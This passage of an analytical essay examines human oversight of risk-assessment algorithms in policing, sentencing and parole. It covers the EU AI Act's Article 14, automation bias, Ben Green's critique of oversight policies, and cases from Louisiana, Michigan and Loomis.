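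Such tools can still count as "high-risk," a category that includes systems police and prisons use to assess a person's risk of reoffending or becoming a crime victim. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary training, authority and support.

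These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for systems of this kind. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2, 2030, to bring systems already in use into compliance.

The act may also not cover the simplest tools. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A checklist whose makers learned the weights from data is a borderline case, and a score sheet that a committee wrote by hand probably falls outside. Recidiviz's statement that its Michigan system is rules-based would therefore matter a good deal in Europe. Yet a Louisiana statute ended the parole board's authority over thousands of prisoners by binding it to the ratings of a formula far simpler than current AI. It makes little difference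 to a prisoner whether a person or a computer chose the weights if nobody at the hearing may question the result.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of it has the same weakness as the *Loomis* warning. The duty to give overseers authority and support looks more promising, because it could require an agency to provide time for each case or to protect staff who disagree with a score. Courts and regulators will have to decide how much the duty requires.

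### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen appear earlier, has made the best-known argument against relying on such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume, without support from the evidence, that people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

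In his view, the failure does more harm than a useless safeguard would. Promising that a human is in charge helps an agency adopt a tool that the public would otherwise reject. When the tool then causes harm, the agency can blame the official who had the power to override it, and the vendor can say that it only offered advice. In *Loomis*, for example, the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use in sentencing before anyone had resolved them, relying on judges to bear them in mind.

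Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the proposal. In October 2026, he told Hendrix (*A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, 2026) that an algorithm can meet the usual standards of accuracy and fairness but fail in use because officials never wanted it or misunderstand its output. For example, Pennsylvania's judges could not find the recommendation on their own forms.

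The evidence from real agencies supports part of Green's argument. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool badly, and nothing suggests that a policy requiring meaningful oversight would have changed that. But he goes too far if he means that people can't oversee these tools at all. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, a minority of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the tool, and Virginia's judges spared young people for a reason the formula couldn't account for. These officials differed from the others in what they knew and how they used it, and an agency can select and train for that.

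Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of having a person decide. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several others, including treating people with dignity, giving reasons, and making someone answerable for the result. It criticizes lawmakers for requiring a human without stating that person's purpose. An official who predicts no better than the formula could still owe Alexander a hearing, because the state is keeping him in prison and he has something to say about it. Green could accept this and still object when an agency uses the hearing as proof that its tool is safe.

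The Louisiana case raises problems for both sides. It shows what can happen to prisoners when a state removes a weak form of human oversight. The old board was inconsistent, and some of its members deferred to the score completely, but it released Allen. The case also shows the limits of public review. Elected legislators debated the bill, heard a claim about efficiency that the board's own figures didn't support, and passed the bill anyway. Green's demand for evidence would have mattered more than the vote, because someone would have had to test whether a moderate rating identifies people whom a unanimous board shouldn't release. The state had the records to do this, since the board had been releasing people with moderate ratings for years.

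Michigan can still collect that kind of evidence before it decides whether to expand its new system. During the pilot, staff could write down the security level they would choose before they see the software's. The department could then publish how often staff changed their minds and what happened to the prisoners whose two levels differed.
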